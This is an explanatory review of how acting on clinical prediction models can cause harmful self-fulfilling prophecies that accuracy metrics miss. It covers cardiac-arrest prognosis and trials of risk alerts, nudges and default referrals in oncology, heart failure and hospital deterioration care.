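*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

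A hypothetical example shows what happens to the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy does not affect those patients' survival. The model is trained on data from years when everyone had radiotherapy, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Slow-growing (100 patients) | Fast-growing (100 patients) | All patients |
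|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted six-month survival | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Actual survival, old policy (everyone has radiotherapy) | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Actual survival, new rule (only slow-growing tumours treated) | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die, but the model's AUC rises. When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of two proportions, which here are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, these were 60 of 100 survivors and 60 of 100 deaths, so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new rule, they are 60 of 80 survivors (75%) and 80 of 120 deaths (67%), so the AUC is about 0.71. The ranking fits the outcomes better because the patients the model ranked lower now do even worse.

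Calibration does reveal the change, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. The Brier score, which usually detects poor calibration, misleadingly improves from 0.24 to 0.22 because the outcome is easier to predict in a group where most patients die.

A hospital that noticed the poor calibration might recalibrate the model, which would make matters worse. The model would then correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. These patients would still fall below the 50% cut-off and go without radiotherapy, but the calibration check would no longer show a problem.

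The same model could have supported a much better rule. If the hospital had given radiotherapy only to patients with predicted survival below 50%, overall survival would have stayed at 50% and half the patients would have avoided the side effects. The hospital could not have used the model's accuracy to choose between the two rules, because the accuracy was the same for both.

### The conditions for hidden harm

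In ordinary usage, a self-fulfilling prediction changes treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a narrower definition that a hospital can check. They call a model, together with its cut-off, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. They call it harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

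A self-fulfilling model in this sense is not always harmful. Suppose a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment works. Those patients do even better than predicted, so the gap in outcomes between them and the patients with a poor prognosis widens. The AUC rises, although nobody is worse off.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether the tumour grows fast, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Before using the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one of the two groups defined by that characteristic. The mix of patients stays the same.

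Under these assumptions, suppose the hospital treats only the patients with the better predicted survival. If the treatment does not reduce survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall, because the survival gap between the groups widens or stays the same. If everyone used to receive the treatment, the group with the poor prognosis loses it and does no better than before. If nobody received it, the group with the good prognosis gains it and does no worse than before.

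A treatment rule based on predicted survival does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. For example, if everyone used to get an effective treatment and the rule reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the other patients do worse without it, and their outcomes seem to confirm the forecast. This happens however accurate the model was on past patients, so good results from testing at other hospitals don't rule it out.

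Only one group's treatment changes in this simple situation, so a hospital can work out what a change in the AUC means.

| Treated before | Treated under the new rule | Group whose treatment changes | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Good prognosis only | Poor prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Good prognosis only | Good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Poor prognosis only | Good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
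| No one | Poor prognosis only | Poor prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this reasoning only for checking, after a hospital has adopted a model without proper testing, whether the model may have done harm. Real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others before they adopt a model, and real models use many variables. In the researchers' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Those simulations kept the same simple structure, so they show that the problem does not depend on unusual numbers, but they do not show how often it occurs in hospitals.

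Their definition of harm also considers only the predicted outcome. A patient might reasonably give up a small chance of longer life to avoid severe side effects. When a treatment is scarce, some patients must go without it, and the hospital needs to know whether those who get it gain more than the others lose. In the radiotherapy example, the rule fails by that measure too, because the patients who keep the treatment don't live any longer for having it.

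### What good calibration means after launch

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts 40% survival for a group of patients before launch. If the prediction is still correct afterwards, the group's survival is still 40%. Either doctors are treating the group as they did before, or their changes to its treatment have made no difference to survival.

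Their conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes too far. Under the better radiotherapy rule, which treats only fast-growing tumours, the model would stay perfectly calibrated while sparing 100 patients a pointless treatment. A model that prompts serious illness conversations can also be valuable without affecting how long anyone lives. The conclusion does apply when a hospital adopts a model to improve the outcome it predicts. If doctors use a model to prevent deaths and its predictions stay accurate, it probably isn't preventing any.

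*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) restates a proof that acting on a well-calibrated model does no harm on average, compared with treating everyone or no one. The proof does not rule out the harm in the radiotherapy example, because it uses net benefit, which counts the treated patients who had the predicted outcome and gives each the same value. Net benefit therefore takes the recorded outcomes as fixed and leaves out differences in how well the treatment works, which cause the harm in that example. The paper also warns that even a well-calibrated model can harm subgroups, and that hospitals usually cannot confirm full calibration.

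### When a useful model appears to get worse

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 60% risk of dying within six months and 100 with a 20% risk. None of them receives a certain drug. The hospital adopts an accurate model and gives the drug to the high-risk patients, which halves their risk to 30%. Deaths fall from 80 to 50.

The model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.57 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. Its calibration also gets worse, since it still predicts a 60% risk for a group in which only 30% die. A hospital that withdrew the model because of these figures would lose the 30 lives the model had been saving. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that hospitals may abandon beneficial models for this reason.

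The direction of the calibration error is more informative than its size. If the model was well calibrated before launch and nothing else has changed, more deaths than predicted in a group suggest that the new rule is harming those patients, while fewer suggest that it is helping them. But treatments and the mix of patients also change for other reasons, so a gap is a reason to investigate but does not show what caused it.

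### Life support after cardiac arrest

In the radiotherapy example, calibration reveals the harm because the hospital has records from when everyone had the treatment. Hospitals often lack comparable records for cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma on life support after doctors restart their hearts. If doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and no one can find out whether they would have woken up.

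Suppose 100 patients have a test result that doctors regard as hopeless, although ten of them would recover with continued care. Doctors and families withdraw life support from all 100, and all of them die. A model trained on these records predicts that patients with this result have no chance of recovery. When the next 100 are treated the same way and die, the prediction looks perfect, with excellent discrimination and calibration. By van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, the model is not harmful, because it has changed nothing. But it gives doctors another reason to continue a practice that leads to ten avoidable deaths in every 100 patients. Comparing predictions before and after launch can reveal a new harm, but not one that was already part of ordinary care.

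Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American medical centre. 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died without it being clear whether they could have recovered: 867 after life support was withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest from organ failure or another arrest. A small group from a panel of 38 international experts reviewed each of these cases, and each member separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

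In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This threshold was easy to meet, since 1% is a very small chance and only one expert had to estimate it that high. At a cut-off of 10%, the share fell to 14%, and all the experts reviewing a case put the chance that high in only 18 of the 1,431 cases. A family may also reasonably choose to stop treatment despite some chance of recovery, especially if the patient would not have wanted the kind of recovery that was likely.

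The experts' estimates are not conclusive, partly because the experts knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients with poor prognoses. They did recognise patients who had recovered when the researchers included 30 such cases without revealing the outcome, but nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died.

### Models trained on unknown outcomes

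Developers who train a model on such records must decide how to handle patients whose potential for recovery nobody observed. They can leave these patients out, assume that none would have recovered, or use experts' estimates. Each choice depends on assumptions the developers cannot check.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways of handling these patients, using records of 2,676 people from one American centre. Life support had been withdrawn from 1,650 of them. The ten models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for about a fifth of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted more than 10%. A family could therefore hear a very different forecast depending on which method was used, and the usual accuracy tests would not reveal the difference.

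Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the experts' reviews in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. They trained one neural network only on patients with known outcomes, and trained others to also match the experts' estimates for the remaining patients. The table compares the first network with the one trained most strongly to match those estimates.

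| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts' estimates, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Strongly matched to experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The networks look equally good on AUC alone. The first gives much higher chances of recovery than the experts do, probably because 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered. Doctors and families had already stopped treatment for many of the patients who looked least likely to wake up. The second network agrees with the experts but is far too pessimistic about patients who did recover. Its Brier score is much worse than the 0.22 it would get by giving every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance of recovery.

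Shen and colleagues treat the choice between such models as a trade-off and do not claim to know the true chances of recovery. That is sensible, because agreement with experts is valuable only if the experts are right. If the experts are too pessimistic, a model trained on their estimates will be too pessimistic as well.

### Evidence from patients who stayed on life support

Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. After a year, 68 were dead or seriously disabled. They examined four warning signs, including absent eye reflexes and very abnormal brain activity. No patient with two or more of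 these signs within the first 14 days had a good outcome.

This is evidence that doctors' pessimism is often justified, and that self-fulfilling predictions do not explain all the deaths. It doesn't prove that the signs are always right. Only 33 patients had good outcomes, so even with no false alarms among them, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The study also left out patients who were taken off life support early, and staff and families knew the test results, which could have influenced later care.

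Single signs were less reliable, especially early. Of the 29 patients who had the eye-reflex test in the first week and later did well, 5 had an unfavourable result. By the second week, only 1 of 33 did. Waiting therefore helps, but doctors and families often decide quickly. In the American study by Elmer and colleagues, half the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

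Some guidelines and trial protocols delay the decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. According to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of severe brain injury, the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours. The protocol for a trial of sedation after cardiac arrest, *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, forbids withdrawal because of a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours or later. The doctor who makes the assessment does not know which trial treatment the patient received and makes no specific recommendation about withdrawal. This separates the forecast from the decision, although a pessimistic forecast will still influence the family and the treating team.

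### Whether a clinician would prevent the harm

In the radiotherapy example, a clinician who knows that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation could prevent the harm. She could accept the model's forecast and still override the recommendation, because the forecast does not measure the treatment effect. This is a stronger argument for clinician oversight than the claim that doctors forecast better than models, which is often false. Meehl's and Dawes's evidence that formulas predict better than experts is a reason to trust a formula's forecast, but not a reason to follow a treatment rule based on it.

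A clinician who shares the hospital's belief that radiotherapy is futile for patients with short life expectancy would not override the recommendation, and forecasting survival more accurately would not help her. If she realised that a patient with a fast-growing tumour had only a 20% chance of surviving without radiotherapy, she would have even more reason under the hospital's rule to withhold it.

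Experience may strengthen the mistaken belief. Elmer and colleagues describe how a death after withdrawal of life support seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor, so doctors become more confident without learning whether they were right. They also cite research suggesting that warning clinicians about bias does little good. In the radiotherapy example, a doctor who sees only a few patients with fast-growing tumours could easily blame the extra deaths on bad luck.

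Outside experts drew different lessons from the radiotherapy paper. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon argued that human oversight is necessary because a model can learn from the past undertreatment of some groups and help continue it. The surgeon Ewen Harrison gave an example in which oversight would probably fail. A hospital intends to use a model to find knee-surgery patients who need intensive rehabilitation, but rehabilitation is scarce, so the hospital gives it to the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, as predicted. Staff can see the forecasts and decide who gets help, but their decisions cause the slow recoveries.

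Clinicians therefore need to ask both whether the forecast is right and how much the treatment would help this patient. They can answer the second question only if someone has studied the treatment's effect in similar patients. Clinicians often know a treatment's average effect from trials, but they seldom know how that effect varies with every characteristic in a model.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

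Developers can instead build models that predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment. Such a model would predict a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. Doctors and patients could then weigh the gain of 20 percentage points against the side effects. For some decisions, the model only needs to predict the risk without treatment, such as the risk that breast cancer will return after surgery if the patient has no further therapy. Doctors can combine that risk with trial evidence of how much the therapy reduces it.

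Randomized trials are the best source of data for these models because assigning treatment at random makes the treated and untreated groups similar at the start. But most trials are too small to show how a treatment's effect varies with many patient characteristics. Hospital records cover many more patients, but in ordinary care doctors choose treatments for reasons that may also affect survival. For instance, older people with lung cancer are less likely to have surgery and more likely to die sooner. Researchers can adjust for age because it is recorded, but not for factors missing from the records.

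Suppose a treatment has no effect on survival. Doctors treat 80 of 100 fit patients and 20 of 100 frail patients. Six-month survival is 80% for fit patients and 40% for frail ones. Survival is therefore 72% among the 100 treated patients (64 fit and 8 frail survivors) and 48% among the 100 untreated patients (16 fit and 32 frail survivors). If frailty is missing from the records, a model will wrongly estimate that the treatment raises survival by 24 percentage points.

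Models that learn treatment effects from hospital records need unconfoundedness, which means that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption is hard to meet when the outcome is survival. Alur and colleagues found that emergency doctors' decisions contained information about patients' outcomes that a standard score lacked. If doctors also act on facts missing from the full health record, the knowledge that makes their judgement valuable will distort the model's estimates of treatment effects. Specialised methods can reduce this distortion, but they rely on further assumptions.

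*Counterfactual Understanding via Retrieval-aware Multimodal Modeling for Time-to-Event Survival Prediction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines clinical records with genetic and other molecular data to predict survival with and without treatment. The researchers state that their method assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that no unmeasured factor affects both treatment choice and survival. On two public datasets, it beat other methods on versions of the C-index and the Brier score. Those measures compare predictions with what happened under the treatment each patient received, so they cannot show whether the predictions for the other option are right. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify who will benefit.

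### Testing the treatment rule

Researchers can also test a treatment rule without first showing that the model predicts treatment effects accurately. If there is already a randomized trial of the treatment, they can look at the patients whose random assignment happened to match the rule. Suppose a radiotherapy trial enrolled 200 patients with slow-growing tumours and 200 with fast-growing ones, and randomly assigned half of each group to radiotherapy. The survival rates are the same as before.

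| Rule | Patients whose assignment matched the rule | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 slow-growing treated, 100 fast-growing treated | 60 + 40 | 50% |
| Treat slow-growing tumours only | 100 slow-growing treated, 100 fast-growing untreated | 60 + 20 | 40% |
| Treat fast-growing tumours only | 100 slow-growing untreated, 100 fast-growing treated | 60 + 40 | 50% |

The hospital could have learned from this table that its planned rule was the worst of the three, before any patient lost treatment because of it. The calculation assumes that doctors would always follow the rule, but some would override it.

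A cluster randomized trial avoids that assumption. Researchers give randomly chosen groups of clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether using a model is safe. Because the trial covers every step from the prediction to the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome, a harmful rule would show up as extra deaths even if the AUC had risen. Comparing one hospital's results before and after launch is cheaper, but other changes in care can distort the comparison.

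Cluster trials are slow and expensive, and they measure average outcomes, so they do not show whether each patient's predictions are correct. In 2024, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested that where a cluster trial is cheap enough, developers can build an ordinary outcome model and use the trial to decide whether hospitals should adopt it. Where a trial would be too costly, impractical or unethical, the researchers prefer models that predict outcomes under each treatment, because developers can then foresee the likely effects of acting on the predictions.

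## What clinicians do when they are shown a predicted risk

A cluster trial can show whether patients do better when their clinicians have access to a model. If the result is disappointing, the predictions may be poor or the treatment may not work. Clinicians may also never look at the predictions, or may look at them without changing the care they give.

### From the model's output to the patient

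*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of a model's prediction into steps. The hospital first makes the prediction available, for example in the patient's record. A clinician then has to see it and consider it while making the decision. Next, the clinician decides whether to follow it. Finally, someone has to carry out the decision, which may not happen if the clinic has no free appointments or the patient refuses.

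Small losses at each step between recommendation and treatment add up. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for 100 patients who would not otherwise get it, and the treatment would lower each patient's risk of death from 40% to 30%. If all 100 received it, ten fewer would die. But suppose clinicians look at the recommendation for 80 patients and follow it for 40, and 30 of those 40 get the treatment. Then only three fewer would die. A trial would need about 4,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

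The benefit of a model also depends on which recommendations clinicians follow. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model recommends treatment for everyone in two equally large groups. The treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. If clinicians follow the recommendation for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the overall risk falls by 9 points. If they do the reverse, it falls by only 5 points, although they follow 70% of the recommendations in both cases.

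Hospital records rarely show every step between a model's prediction and a treatment decision. Researchers can see which treatment a patient received and work out what the model would have recommended, but a match does not prove that the model influenced the doctor, who may have chosen the same treatment without looking at the prediction. Randomized trials avoid this problem because the control group shows what clinicians do without the model.

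### Giving doctors a forecast

The first large trial was the second phase of SUPPORT, the American study whose model ranked patients about as well as their doctors did. In the first phase, researchers had observed ordinary care and found that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They also found that doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders in the last two days of the patient's life.

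The second phase tested a programme to improve care on 4,804 patients. Connors, Dawson and colleagues published the results in 1995 in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They randomly assigned groups of doctors to the programme or to usual care. Doctors in the programme received their patients' predicted chance of surviving to each day of the next six months, along with forecasts of disability and of the likely outcome of CPR. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

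The programme had almost no effect. In the programme group, 40% of patients discussed their wishes about CPR with a doctor, compared with 37% of other patients. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders earlier. Patients did not spend significantly less time in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died, and their pain did not improve. Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing which patients did not want CPR, but that difference could have been due to chance.

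Most of the forecasts reached the doctors. According to Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, staff delivered the third-day reports on time in 83% of cases. For each patient, the nurses averaged 3.5 contacts with physicians, 8.5 with the patient and 11.7 with other staff. Patients' own accounts of their preferences were harder to get, and were unavailable in 56% of cases in the first week.

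Critics offered many explanations for the failure. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted them into 11 groups and examined ten, including that doctors had ignored the nurses, that the programme had been too polite, and that usual care was not seriously flawed. They judged each of the ten inadequate. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were not neutral judges of how well the team had carried it out. Several small causes could also together explain the failure, even if none does alone.

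A more recent trial gave clinicians a forecast without involving a nurse. In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), the Yale cardiologist Tariq Ahmad says that researchers had spent decades developing risk scores for heart failure without testing whether they improve care. His team randomly assigned 3,124 patients in hospital with heart failure to an alert group or to usual care. When clinicians entered orders for patients in the alert group, they saw the patient's predicted risk of death within a year, with a coloured bar from very low to very high. The alert did not recommend any treatment.

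In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% in the other group, according to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022). Clinicians in both groups prescribed heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care at similar rates.

The alert also asked clinicians whether the predicted risk seemed right. Most (63.6%) answered "not sure", while 29.3% called the risk appropriate and only 7% thought it too high or too low (2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure*). Some who answered "not sure" may have thought hard about the figure, but that answer is also an easy way to dismiss an alert. Ahmad acknowledged in MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes*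 that many clinicians may have paid little or no attention.

Most of the alerts also reported low risks, with about 74% of patients at 15% or less and only about 6% above 30%. The cardiologist Harriette Van Spall, quoted in The Hospitalist's *No differences seen in discharge meds*, pointed out that most patients had a type of heart failure for which no treatment depended on a risk score. The alert had the best chance of changing care for the few high-risk patients, for instance by prompting a referral to palliative care. But among these patients, clinicians referred 15.6% in the alert group and 23.4% in the usual-care group. With so few patients, that difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the alert helped.

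### When doctors accept the forecast

REVEAL-HF leaves open whether clinicians ignored the predicted risk or read it and found no use for it. An experiment with written cases is more informative. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 American oncologists descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss plans for future care. They then saw the same case with a forecast from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

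The researchers counted an oncologist's estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from an adjusted prognostic index. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from forecasts that gave a length of time, such as 18 to 24 months. Telling oncologists only how a patient's prognosis compared with that of their other patients made no clear difference.

The researchers centred the imaginary forecasts on the same figures they used to score the oncologists' answers. The gain in accuracy therefore shows that the oncologists accepted the forecasts, but not that a real algorithm would improve their accuracy as much.

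Accepting the forecast barely affected clinicians' decisions. After seeing it, they changed 1.3% of their recommendations about care planning and 0.7% of those about palliative care. One reason is that many had already recommended these steps. Before seeing the forecast, 98% wanted to discuss future care with the patient with the worst prognosis, and 94% would refer that patient to palliative care. Only 43% would refer the patient with the best prognosis, but a life expectancy of about three years gave the others no new reason to refer.

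More oncologists could have changed their minds in the intermediate case, where more than a quarter had not initially recommended palliative care, but hardly any did. They may have wanted to stay consistent with the answer they had given moments earlier. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the forecast may not have changed the expected survival enough to cross the doctors' threshold for recommending palliative care, or that the doctors may have been considering limits on time and staff.

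Oncologists recommended these steps more often in the survey than they do in practice. This suggests they often know what they should do but don't get round to it, which a more accurate forecast would not fix.

### Adding a reminder or a default

Ahmad concluded from REVEAL-HF that an alert needs to recommend an action. He also led PROMPT-HF, a trial of alerts that recommended drugs from treatment guidelines during clinic visits by patients whose hearts pumped weakly (Healio, *EHR alerts boosted prescription of guideline-recommended heart failure therapies*, 2022). Of the patients whose clinicians got alerts, 36.2% started a new class of drug or had a dose increased, compared with 26.2% of the others (I.M. Matters, 2022).

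Only 25% of the clinicians who received alerts accepted the recommendations immediately, while 48% said they would deal with them later. Those who declined mostly gave specific reasons, such as low blood pressure, kidney failure or the patient's refusal. PROMPT-HF did not test a survival-risk model, and its patients differed from those in REVEAL-HF, so the comparison between the two trials is only suggestive.

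The best evidence on prompts that use predicted survival comes from cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics began with usual care. Every four weeks, two more of the eight clinic groups, in random order, switched to a programme that included the prompts.

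Each Thursday, clinicians in the programme received an email comparing their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues'. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of death within 180 days, excluding those with a risk below 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's visit, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out of the reminder or the patient had had such a conversation in the previous two months.

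The share of high-risk patients' visits that led to a conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. The trial cannot show which part of the programme caused the rise. Comparison with colleagues is unlikely to explain it alone, because clinicians had already received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues for about a year before the trial, and these continued until their clinic switched to the programme. Manz and colleagues think sending the reminders by default may have mattered most.

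The trial also cannot show how much the predicted risk contributed. To find out, researchers would have to send the same reminders about patients chosen in a simpler way, such as everyone whose cancer had spread. Conversation rates rose by nearly 2 percentage points even among patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because the programme made clinicians think about prognosis more often. The researchers counted only conversations documented in a standard template, so better record-keeping may also explain part of the increase.

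Even with the programme, clinicians recorded no conversation for about 85% of high-risk patients' visits. This somewhat overstates the failure, because the researchers counted only one visit per patient in each four-week period, and clinicians may have held some conversations later.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, the 40-week follow-up, found that the increase in conversations lasted. It also compared the care patients received near death.

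| Care of patients who died | Usual care | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrolled in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |

Only the difference in late cancer treatment was statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Just 24 patients in the usual-care group had such treatment, and the result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw figures imply about 30% lower odds of late treatment, but the estimate became 75% lower odds after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period. Among the high-risk patients, who were the subject of the reminders, the share who had late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be chance. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

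A default referral is a stronger intervention than a reminder. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested default referrals in 15 community clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive-tract cancer. Their algorithm gave patients points for meeting criteria adapted from national palliative care guidelines, rather than estimating their survival risk.

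In seven randomly chosen clinics, the patient's clinician received a message that the patient qualified for palliative care. The clinician could cancel the referral by replying, and was asked to give a reason. If the clinician did not cancel within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% in the other clinics.

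Clinicians cancelled the referral for 31 of the 296 patients in the default group. Of the remaining 265 patients, 99 did not agree to an appointment, about three times the number of referrals that clinicians cancelled. Clinicians' most common reason for cancelling was that the patient's symptoms or condition were not bad enough. Some clinicians thought it was too early for palliative care, although national guidelines endorse early palliative care alongside cancer treatment.

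As in Pennsylvania, it is less clear whether patients benefited. Among the patients who died, 6 of 92 in the default group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 in the other group. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Quality of life did not improve, but only about half the patients who answered the first questionnaire answered the last one, so the trial could have missed a benefit.

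### Calling a team automatically

A hospital can also send the alert to someone other than the patient's own doctor. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, where alerts automatically called a rapid response team. These teams are critical care specialists who go to the bedside when a patient is getting worse.

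The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. The organisers decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The Hospitalist describes the index as predicting whether a patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die, so it is not purely a survival-risk model. When a high score automatically calls the team, the score causes one of the events it is meant to predict, and the hospital can no longer use those calls to check the index's accuracy.

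After the hospitals introduced the alerts, staff activated the team in 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3% (Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*). Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Choose New Jersey's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration*, which covers a total of 23,132 patients.

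This was not a randomized trial, so other changes may explain some or all of the fall in deaths. The raw figures imply 24% lower odds of death, and adjusting for differences in patients' risk reduced this to 18%. Adjusting for differences the researchers could not measure might have reduced it further. For example, if nurses began recording vital signs more often, the index might have flagged some patients who were less ill, and the death rate among flagged patients would have fallen even if no deaths were prevented.

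Even if the alerts saved lives, the index may be only part of the reason. The hospitals also trained staff and raised awareness of deterioration, and the researchers credit the combination (Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). In a comparison of six early-warning scores by Edelson (2024), the index was among the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.81. The best score had an AUC of 0.90, and a simpler score without AI had 0.83. A mediocre model may therefore help patients if skilled staff respond quickly.

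*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier study of the same index, used a stronger design. Alerts prompted nurses and physicians at one academic hospital to assess the patient together. The study estimated the effect of the alerts by comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with similar patients who scored just below it. The alerts lowered the risk of needing the rapid response team, moving to intensive care or having a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

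In that study, fewer calls to the rapid response team counted as an improvement, whereas the plan in New Jersey included more calls. Both can be right, because nurses and doctors who act early may make a call unnecessary. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of whether patients benefited.

Studies that compare patients whose clinicians acted on an alert with patients whose clinicians did not are much less reliable, because clinicians choose which alerts to act on. In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of flagged patients within 24 hours, and these patients had about half as many cardiac arrests as the other flagged patients. But if clinicians did less for patients who were already dying, those patients' deaths would make ignoring an alert look more dangerous than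 it was. A randomized trial of a similar system is planned. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describes the existing evidence for early-warning scores and rapid response systems as limited and inconsistent.

### What clinicians say about these tools

Interviews can suggest reasons for clinicians' behavior that trials miss. *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 oncologists, nurses, social workers and other cancer team members about a model that predicts death within six months. None had used the model yet, so they could only describe what they expected to do.

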